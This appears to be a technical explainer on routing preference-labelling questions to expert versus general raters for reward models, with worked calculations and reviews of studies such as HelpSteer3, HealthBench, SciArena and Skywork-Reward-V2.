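Each teacher m has a reliability β_m and a fee f_m. The aim is to maximise the expected total of value earned minus fees paid, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where γ is below 1. Active teacher selection keeps a probability for every possible set of values and simulates possible futures to decide whether to ask a teacher and which one to ask.

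In one test, the system recommended conferences to a student and could ask three professors which types of paper were most relevant. The professors' reliabilities were 0, 0.01 and 50. Asking a question only meant going a day without making a recommendation. Over 20 versions of the task, active selection earned more than methods that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. When the professor was chosen at random, the system earned less and typically failed to find the best conference.

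The comparison with the fixed-period methods is less informative than it looks, because those methods had to rely on the middle professor. In Freedman and colleagues' example, the paper types have relevance scores of 8, 5 and 1, and a professor with β = 0.01 prefers the best type to the worst only 51.7% of the time. The comparison with a random professor is stronger evidence that choosing whom to ask matters.

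A second experiment used realistic prices for its "teachers", which were ways of detecting COVID-19 in a vaccine trial: a symptom survey at $1.20, an antigen test at $42 and a laboratory test at $62. After scaling, these became costs of 0.06, 2.1 and 3.1 points. Active selection identified the best vaccine with few tests. A method that vaccinated at every step and never tested earned slightly more reward but did not identify the best vaccine.

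Whether a question is worth asking depends on how long the answer will be useful. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a lasting improvement of 1 point per step is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99), or 100 points. A test that uses up 3.1 points is therefore worthwhile if it raises later rewards by more than 0.031 points per step. By the same reasoning, a developer who will serve a model to many users can justify a high price for an expert label if the label changes what the model learns.

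### When a less reliable rater is more informative

A less reliable teacher is sometimes a better one to ask than the most reliable teacher. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman et al., 2023) shows that teachers' mistakes can reveal the size of a preference. Suppose the learner knows that A is better than B, but not whether it leads by 1 point or by 3. The scaled formula predicts how often teachers of different reliability will choose A in each case.

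| Teacher's β | A leads by 1 | A leads by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 4 | 98% | 100% |

The teacher with β = 4 almost always chooses A whether its lead is 1 point or 3, so 20 answers would barely distinguish the two leads. The teacher with β = 1 would choose A about 15 times if the lead were 1 point and 19 times if it were 3. Answers from a teacher with β = 0 give no information about the lead.

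Barnett and colleagues' method asks the teacher whose next answer should bring the learner's estimate closest to the truth. They tested it on simulated restaurant ratings with 21 teachers, whose reliabilities ranged from 0 to 4. Across 100 questions, it learned the ratings more accurately than a method that always asked the most reliable teacher. It tended to ask reliable teachers at first, to establish which restaurants were better, and then less reliable ones, to estimate how much better they were.

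The system can need a very large number of answers. In the conference example, it has to determine whether the best paper type scores 8 or 6, while the second type scores 5. The professor with β = 50 gives the same answer in both cases. The professor with β = 0.01 prefers the best type 50.75% of the time if it scores 8 and 50.25% if it scores 6, so only this professor's answers help tell the two cases apart. Doing so with error rates of 5% would take about 108,000 comparisons.

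When judging factual correctness, the developer usually needs to know which answer is right before asking how much better it is. Barnett and colleagues find that raters with a higher β, who more reliably choose the better item, are more informative when the learner has no idea which item is better. An expert who has found an error can also say how serious it is, which is much easier than inferring its seriousness from other people's mistakes.

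The method also needs mistakes to become rarer as the true difference grows. A non-expert who follows tone picks the confident answer equally often whether the error at stake is a trivial slip or a fatal dose, so their error rate doesn't reflect how serious the error is. Treating this rater as merely noisy can lead the learner to favor the wrong answer. If the learner sets β to 0.2 and the rater chooses the wrong answer to the screening question 65% of the time, the learner infers that this answer is better by 0.62 / 0.2, or 3.1 points. Barnett and colleagues assume that the learner knows every β in advance and acknowledge that their formula does not represent systematic bias.

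### Two fields and three raters

To see what routing can save, suppose a developer has equal numbers of questions about medicine and tax law. A medical specialist charges $12 per question and a tax specialist $8. Each is right 95% of the time in their own field and 60% in the other. A generalist charges $3 and is right 80% of the time in both fields. That 80% is an average. The generalist can check 70% of the questions and is right on 95% of those, but is right on only 45% of the rest, some of which are conflict pairs.

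| Rule | Correct labels | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a rater at random | 78% | $7.67 |
| Always ask the generalist | 80% | $3.00 |
| Always ask the specialist in that field | 95% | $10.00 |
| Generalist refers every question they can't check | 95% | $6.00 |
| Generalist refers half of those questions | 87.5% | $4.50 |

Random assignment costs more than twice as much as using the generalist alone, and its labels are slightly worse because the specialists spend half their time outside their fields. Sending every question to the matching specialist gives 15 more correct labels per 100 questions than using the generalist. Each extra correct label costs $60 in medicine and $33 in tax law. If the developer values a correct label at $40, only the tax questions should go to a specialist.

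Referral lowers the price of an extra correct label to $24 in medicine and $16 in tax law because it uses the specialists only where the generalist needs them. But the saving depends on the generalist noticing which questions they can't check. If they miss half of these, their labels on the missed questions are probably worse than the 45% average, since they are likely to overlook questions where the wrong answer looks obviously right.

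The developer also has to sort the questions correctly. If 10% go to the wrong specialist, the specialists' accuracy falls from 95% to 91.5%. A question that spans both fields may have no suitable rater, and the developer might do better to split it into claims and send each to the person who can check it.

If strict routing sends every tax question to the same specialist, that specialist's preference for short answers looks like a feature of good tax advice. The developer also has no overlapping labels for comparing raters and never learns that someone is better in another field than expected. Assigning a small share of questions at random, or to two raters, would reveal both the specialist's preference and other raters' unexpected expertise.

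### Predicting who can judge a question

Credentials are the easiest evidence to collect. On GPQA, specialists did far better than skilled people from other fields, so training in the right field matters a great deal. A degree alone is much weaker evidence. Pota interviewed expert data labellers for *Expertise as Proxy* and reports that model developers and labour platforms define experts as people with master's or doctoral degrees in relevant subjects. The platforms don't make clear how they assign these credentials. Pota also argues that in the humanities, where experts need not converge on one answer, calling someone an expert can make a contested judgment look like ground truth.

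A rater with a genuine credential may still lack the skill a question requires. A router that assigns questions by subject would send the screening question to a doctor, although a statistician might answer it more reliably.

Past accuracy measures the skill directly, but it requires many tests. With 200 raters, 20 fields and 20 gold items for each combination, a project would need 80,000 test answers. It would need fewer if it started from each rater's overall record. If a rater is right 80% of the time across all fields, and the project counts that record as ten gold items with eight correct, a score of 3 out of 5 in tax law gives an estimate of (8 + 3) / 15, or 73%. This works poorly for specialists, because their overall record is a poor guide to their accuracy in any one field.

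Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate a teacher's relative β from repeated choices on one pair. For example, a teacher who picks the better item 95% of the time has about seven times the β of one who picks it 60% of the time. The developer has to know which item is better, since a group that agrees on the wrong one would otherwise look reliable.

Stated confidence is easy to collect and somewhat informative. Prelec and colleagues' figures imply that weighting votes by confidence produced about 15% fewer errors than a simple majority vote. But a rater can be confident because they know the subject or because the answer is persuasive. On the screening question, someone who believes that 99% follows directly from the test's accuracy may be more confident than someone who has done the calculation and wants to check it.

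When raters can abstain, those with low confidence give no label. In the pool of 20% experts and 80% non-experts, the correct answer to a conflict pair comes out ahead once experts supply more than 25% of the labels. If every expert answers, this requires slightly more than a quarter of the non-experts to abstain. If a tenth of the experts abstain, it requires about a third of the non-experts to do so.

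This assumes that abstaining has nothing to do with how a non-expert would have voted. Suppose instead that 30% of the non-experts follow tone and always choose the confident answer, while the other 70% toss a coin, which gives the same 65% overall. If only the coin-tossers abstain, because they realise that they don't know, the correct answer's share of the labels falls from 47% to 43%. If only the tone-followers abstain, it rises to 62%. The first case seems more likely, because people who find an answer convincing have little reason to abstain.

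Pay per label discourages abstention further. A developer can counter this with gold items that earn a rater 1 point for a correct choice, cost c points for a wrong one and score 0 for an abstention. A rater whose chance of being right is p then gains by answering only if

p > c / (1 + c),

which is 75% when c = 3. A rater who is sure that the answer is 99% will still choose it, but on gold items of that kind they will lose points, and the developer can stop sending them similar questions.

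## Training on expert labels alone or with general labels

Even when a developer matches questions to experts well, the experts will label only a small part of the data. The developer must then choose whether to train on these labels alone or add the far more numerous general labels, which come from raters not selected for their ability to verify the answers. Training on expert labels alone is noisy because there are so few of them, but the general labels may share a bias.

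### Bias against quantity

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people who can check two kinds of answer would choose the first kind. A common measure of an estimate's quality is its mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true rate. For n independent labels that favour the first kind with probability p, it is

bias² + p(1 − p)/n,

where the bias is the difference between p and the true rate. More labels shrink the second term but not the first. If general labels misstate the rate by 15 percentage points, their squared error never falls below 0.15², or 0.0225. Unbiased expert labels have only the second term, which is at most 0.25/n. With 12 labels this is 0.0208, so 12 expert labels already do better than any number of general ones.

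The result reverses when the bias is small and experts are scarce.

| Bias of general labels | Squared error with unlimited general labels | Expert labels needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 0.0225 | 12 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 100 |
| 2 points | 0.0004 | 625 |
| 1 point | 0.0001 | 2,500 |

These numbers apply to a single rate, but a reward model has to cover many. If a developer spreads 100 expert labels over 20 fields, each field gets five, and the squared error can reach 0.05, more than twice that of general labels with a 15-point bias. A reward model can apply some of what it learns in one field to others, so it needs fewer expert labels than 20 separate estimates would.

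Cost limits the number of expert labels. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that handle images, researchers offered subject experts $250 an hour. At that rate, 2,500 labels would cost about $52,000 if each took five minutes, and more than $300,000 if each took half an hour.

The developer can also mix the two sources. With 12 expert labels and unlimited general labels biased by 15 points, a simple average of the two estimates has a squared error of 0.0108, about half that of either source alone. But on a conflict pair in the 20/80 pool, 47% of pooled labels favour the correct answer, compared with 95% of expert labels. The same average then has a squared error of 0.059, compared with 0.004 for the 12 experts alone. Before mixing the sources, the developer therefore needs to know roughly how large the bias is, which can't be determined from the general labels.

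### Specialist raters in HelpSteer3

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset of 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA built partly with specialists. More than 6,400 people took part. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science and engineering (STEM) questions, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency to judge text in one of 13 languages other than English. A general group had lower entry requirements. Three to five people judged each pair, and they could search the web to check claims but could not use language models.

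The specialists agreed with one another about as much as the general raters did, with a weighted kappa of 0.894 for STEM and 0.896 for general questions. Both figures describe the data after the team kept only the three closest judgments on each pair and dropped pairs where even those three differed widely. This filtering can produce agreement by itself. If five people toss coins, at least three get the same side, so keeping the three closest results gives perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on the graded scale used for HelpSteer3, but the filter may still remove the judgment of the one rater who noticed an error.

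Wang and colleagues also trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on different parts of the data and tested the resulting models on the benchmarks RM-Bench and JudgeBench. This is the closest thing to a comparison of specialist and general labels. In the "hard" pairs of RM-Bench, the worse answer is longer or more heavily formatted, which makes them similar to conflict pairs.

| Training labels | Pairs in subset | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | JudgeBench |
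|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 77.1% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| STEM | 4,918 | 78.4% | 70.1% | 68.9% |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5% | 52.2% | 72.0% |
| General, STEM and code | 32,413 | 79.9% | 71.1% | 73.7% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 82.4% | 80.0% | 69.4% |
| All four | 40,476 | 78.5% | 71.9% | 68.9% |

Training on the STEM labels worked about as well as training on the general ones, with roughly a quarter as many pairs. Better raters may explain this, but the prompts also differed, and scores may stop rising after a few thousand pairs. Training on the general, STEM and code labels together worked better on both benchmarks than training on any one of them alone.

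The reward model trained on the code specialists' labels was right 94.0% of the time when the better answer was also longer or more formatted, but only 52.2% of the time on hard pairs, where style favoured the worse answer. Wang and colleagues note that they told these raters to consider comments and coding style, whereas the benchmarks score only whether the code is correct. The model trained on multilingual labels did best on hard pairs, although its raters were chosen for fluency and not for technical knowledge. The rating instructions and the differences between the answers seem to have mattered at least as much as the raters' backgrounds.

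Scale AI, which sells labelling, recruited and managed the general, STEM and code raters. Labelling companies gain if developers conclude that they need specialists. Wang and colleagues cite the fact that leading AI companies keep hiring specialists as a sign that specialists' labels are valuable, but this shows only that those companies expect a benefit.

### How often physicians agree

In OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical answers, physicians decide whether an answer meets a stated criterion, which is a narrower question than which of two answers is better. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions, made by 186 physicians on 34 criteria. Most cases had two graders, and the graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases. If two physicians passed answers at random at the overall pass rate of 77%, they would disagree 35%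 of the time.

If every criterion had a right answer and physicians erred independently, a 22.5% disagreement rate would mean each physician was right about 87% of the time. Their accuracy would be lower if they tended to make the same errors, and higher if some disagreements came from different views of what a good answer should do. Such differences probably matter, because a panel of three language models classified 70% of the criteria as normative rather than factual or procedural.

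The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in the decisions, the criterion explained 15.8%, and the rest depended on the case. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, disagreement fell by just 0.06 percentage points. The physicians may still have differed in accuracy, because the 2.4% measures how lenient each one was, and two physicians who pass equally many answers may be right about different ones.

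Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. A developer might therefore gain more from clarifying a vague prompt than from adding a physician, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation. Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect of grading within one's own specialty, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they graded. This test was weak enough that it could have missed a real effect, like the specialists' advantage on GPQA.

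Physicians also disagree about which questions are hard, so it is harder to rely on them to pass difficult cases to someone else. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians agreed on whether an answer was correct 84.1% of the time, for a kappa of 0.61. They agreed much less on how difficult the questions were, scoring only 0.21 on a similar measure. Agreement also varied with the kind of judgment in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), where individual physicians' kappas were 0.64 to 0.81 for matching evidence and 0.48 to 0.69 for applying it.

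### Researchers' votes in SciArena

In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked researchers which of two answers to a question about the scientific literature they preferred overall. The 102 researchers in the first phase had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. The dataset has 20,832 votes. Voters could also reject both answers, which they did 2.8% of the time, so fewer votes were forced choices between two bad answers.

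On 400 test pairs, a second researcher from a closely related field agreed with the first 82% of the time. Researchers who judged the same pair again after at least two weeks repeated their choice 94% of the time. If random slips were the only cause of disagreement, these two rates would be about the same, so most of the disagreement came from stable differences in knowledge or taste.

Zhao and colleagues also estimated how features of an answer affect votes and compared their results with published coefficients for users of two general platforms. A positive coefficient means voters favour the feature.

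| Feature | SciArena | General platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.141 | 0.25 (Chatbot Arena), 0.33 (Search Arena) |
| Number of citations | 0.039 | 0.209 (Search Arena) |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.155 | 0.29 (Search Arena) |
| Irrelevant or contradicting citations | −0.154 | 0.27 (Search Arena) |

Users of Search Arena rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones, while the researchers on SciArena penalised them. One would expect this if the researchers checked sources and the general users mostly did not. But the platforms also differ in their questions and models, and SciArena removes formatting from answers, so the gap does not isolate the effect of expertise. The length effect is also uncertain, since Hou and colleagues found none in their SciArena data.

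A published researcher is also not an expert rater on every question in the dataset. Someone may ask what trends are emerging in a field because they don't know. When three of the authors reviewed 150 votes from the wider scientific community, they could not judge 17 because the subject was unfamiliar. They considered 9.0% of the remaining votes wrong and another 17.3% debatable.

### Clinicians who prefer the less accurate answer

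Experts' overall preferences can differ from their own accuracy ratings. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 comparisons from more than 736 clinicians, who also scored answers from −2 to +2 on accuracy, harmlessness and other qualities. The clinicians' most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, received a failing accuracy score (−1 or −2) in 18.4% of ratings, compared with 3.3% for DeepSeek-Chat, which ranked third in preference.

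The ranking is weak evidence because the models did not all answer the same questions. Across the twelve models listed, the correlation between preference and the rate of failing harmlessness scores is about −0.06, so preference barely predicts harm. The paper reports −0.61, which would mean that preferred models failed less often, but that figure does not match its table of results.

The analysis of individual choices avoids the problem of unequal questions. Surface features were slightly better than a clinician's scores for accuracy and harmlessness at predicting which answer the clinician chose. But the surface features included length, clarity and completeness. Completeness is not purely a matter of style in medicine, because an omitted warning can be dangerous. Elhassan and colleagues also count a choice as uninformative about safety when both answers have the same safety score, but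 a clinician can reasonably choose the clearer answer in those cases.

An expert who recognises an error may still choose the answer that contains it. Elhassan and colleagues address this by reversing a preference label if the clinician gave the rejected answer a higher score for accuracy or harmlessness, then refitting the Bradley-Terry model. Anyone using this rule must also decide what to do when one answer is more accurate and the other less harmful.

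### What an expert-only subset leaves out

Keeping only the questions that experts can settle removes many of those on which an honest answer would express doubt. This can train a reward model to favour confidence even if every expert label is right. Suppose the correct answer is also the more confident one in 70% of the settled pairs. A reward model that can't tell which answer is correct can still predict the labels from tone, and it fits them best by scoring the more confident answer log(0.70/0.30), or 0.85 points, higher. On an unsettled question, the model would then score a confident guess above an admission of ignorance.

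The source of the answers can cause a similar problem. Developers of medical models often avoid collecting comparisons by treating a reference answer as preferred and a model's answer as rejected. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) reports that a model trained this way got better at satisfying the preference objective without necessarily correcting the clinical error. The reference and model answers differed in length and wording as well as accuracy, and the differences in style were easier to learn.

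One precaution is to match the style of the expert and model answers. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) describes 1,473 cardiology pairs, each with one answer from an expert and one from AMIE, a medical dialogue system. The expert's answer counted as better by default. The experts wrote shorter and more specific answers than AMIE did, so the researchers rewrote AMIE's answers in the experts' style. Otherwise, the reward model could have scored well by preferring short answers, which patients may not want.

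### Separate scores for correctness and clarity

If experts' choices mix facts with taste, a developer can ask them only about the facts. Experts supply labels for correctness, users or general raters supply labels for clarity, and the developer fits one score to each:

total score = correctness + w × clarity,

where w sets how much clarity counts. In the 20/80 pool, the experts' labels give a correct answer a lead of 2.94 points. If we treat the non-experts' preference for confident answers as a preference about clarity, it is worth 0.62 points. With w = 1, the correct answer to a conflict pair leads by 2.32 points, whereas the pooled reward put it 0.12 points behind. It stays ahead as long as w is below 4.7. With experts who are right only 77% of the time, the rough estimate for GPQA, the correctness lead falls to 1.21 points and w must stay below about 2.

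Among equally correct answers, the clearest ranks highest, as most users would want. But choosing w requires a value judgment that can't be derived from expert labels. No amount of clarity should make up for recommending a fatal dose, so a developer may prefer to compare clarity only among answers whose correctness score passes a threshold.

The MultiPref dataset records raters' expertise and their separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness (*ResponseRank*, 2025), so researchers could train a correctness score on the experts' truthfulness labels alone. This method assumes that experts can judge correctness separately from an answer's other qualities, and that the reward model can recognise in unlabelled pairs what made answers correct in the labelled ones. If the model can't recognise a false claim in a new field, its correctness score there may measure little more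 than style.

### Expert labels as a validation set

A developer can also use a small number of expert labels to choose between reward models instead of to train one. The developer trains several models on general labels, perhaps with different weights for different raters, and keeps the one that agrees best with the experts. This takes fewer expert labels than training because the labels only have to distinguish between a few candidates. With 200 expert-labelled pairs, the measured accuracy of a reward model that is right 75% of the time has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a 10-point gap between two models but not a 3-point gap.

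The test becomes misleading if a developer uses it too often. Suppose 20 reward models are each correct 75% of the time and their errors are independent. The best of them will score about 81% on the 200 pairs by luck, so the developer needs a second set of expert labels to measure that model's accuracy.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* goes further by reweighting the training data so that a reward model trained on mixed sources does well on a chosen target dataset. If the target consists of expert labels, general labels that help predict them get more weight. Both uses assume that the expert pairs resemble the pairs the developer will use the reward model to judge, including in their share of conflict pairs.

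### Correcting general labels with a few expert ones

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses a small set of trusted labels to measure the errors in a large set of cheap ones and then subtracts those errors. The original paper, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), uses a machine's predictions as the cheap labels, but general raters' labels can take their place. Following the version in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate of a rate is

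λ × (average general label on unchecked items) + average over checked items of (expert label − λ × general label),

where each label is 1 or 0, checked items are those that experts have also labelled, and λ sets how much to rely on the general labels. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even if the general labels are biased.

Suppose general raters accept 65% of 10,000 answers as correct. Experts check another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same source, and accept 52%. General raters accept 67% of the same 200, so they are 15 points too generous. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is

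0.65 + (0.52 − 0.67) = 0.50.

The gain in precision depends on how closely the general labels follow the expert ones. If the general raters wrongly accepted 36 of the 200 answers and wrongly rejected 6, the standard error at λ = 1 is 3.1 points, compared with 3.5 for the expert labels alone. The best λ is about 0.63, which gives an estimate of 50.7% with a standard error of 2.8 points. The 200 expert labels are then as informative as about 310 would be alone. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) points out that at λ = 0 the formula returns the experts' estimate, which is 52% here. If the general labels were unrelated to correctness, λ = 0 would be the best choice, and the 10,000 general labels would add nothing.

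The correction requires that the checked items represent the unchecked ones. Suppose the general raters are 5 points too generous on the easiest 80% of answers and 55 points too generous on the rest, so that they are again 15 points too generous on average. If experts check only the hard answers, a developer who subtracts 55 points from everything gets an estimate of 10% instead of 50%. Routing difficult questions to experts creates this problem. A developer can correct for it by recording each item's chance of selection and weighting each checked item by the inverse of that chance, as long as every item had some chance of being selected. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work that applies the method to AI evaluation assumes that selection does not depend on earlier labels, though newer versions relax this assumption.

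A developer cannot reuse a correction from one task on another. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), GPT-5, acting as a judge, gave one set of diagnostic cases an average score of 59%, 15 points below the physicians' score. Gemini matched the physicians on those cases but gave lower scores than they did on another set.

To train a reward model this way, a developer can correct the loss instead of a rate:

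average loss with general labels on unchecked pairs + average over checked pairs of (loss with expert label − loss with general label).

If the checked pairs are a random sample, this equals, on average, the loss that expert labels on every pair would have given. But with 200 checked pairs and 10,000 unchecked ones, each checked pair has 50 times the weight of an unchecked one, and a large reward model may memorise the checked pairs instead of learning from them. *DeDPO* (2026) uses a related correction to train image generators on inexpensive synthetic preferences, but it does not test factual claims.

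Expert labels can also be used to improve the general predictions before correcting them. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) splits the scarce expert labels into separate sets for these two steps. A predictor usually fits its training labels too closely, so reusing them for the correction would understate its errors.

### Small verified sets that guide larger ones

Language models can also extend expert judgment by imitating it on pairs that no person has checked. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived general principles from 7,034 examples in which physicians had corrected machine-written scoring criteria, then used those principles to write criteria for new medical questions. This assumes that the principles also cover the new questions.

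Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, applied a similar idea to 40 million preference pairs collected from public sources. In the first stage, people verified a "gold" set of pairs. The team trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs, tested it on the gold set, and searched the unverified data for pairs similar to those the model had done badly on. When the model gave the verified choice a probability p of 0.5 or less, the search returned up to eight similar pairs. Otherwise it returned 8(1 − p), rounded up, so a correct choice with p = 0.9 led to one new pair. Language models labelled the new pairs after seeing similar gold examples, and the team repeated the process eight times.

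In the second stage, the team trained another reward model on the gold set alone and used it to filter the remaining data automatically. A pair could be kept without relabelling if its original label agreed with this model and with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the final 26 million pairs scored 83.4% on the correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, compared with 64.4% for the best earlier open reward model in the main comparison.

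In the experiments, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial reward model, but a model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat a previous leader almost nine times its size. In one test round, filtering by people raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 points for filtering by language models alone.

A separate test compared three ways for the same people to label similar sets of pairs.

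| What the annotators had | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and criteria for judging it | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a strict checking procedure | +3.2 |

The first gain is smaller than the 0.6-point differences between the three sets before labelling, so it may be noise. The third is large enough to suggest that the ability to verify answers matters more than simply having a human rater. The procedure required annotators to search the web to check factual claims and to test code by running it, which can make a non-expert rater an expert on many questions. However, the scores average several benchmarks and do not measure factual correctness separately. Annotators who consulted language models may also have adopted some of the models' errors.

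The method relies on the gold set to cover the relevant kinds of mistake in the pairs that nobody checked. In an experimental version, Liu, Zeng and colleagues reversed the labels of discarded pairs and added the pairs to the training data. This raised the average score from 85.8 to 88.6, so most of the original labels were presumably wrong. But in a field where the gold set has few conflict pairs, the language models and both reward models may favor confident answers, as the raters do, and the filter could then discard or reverse correct labels.
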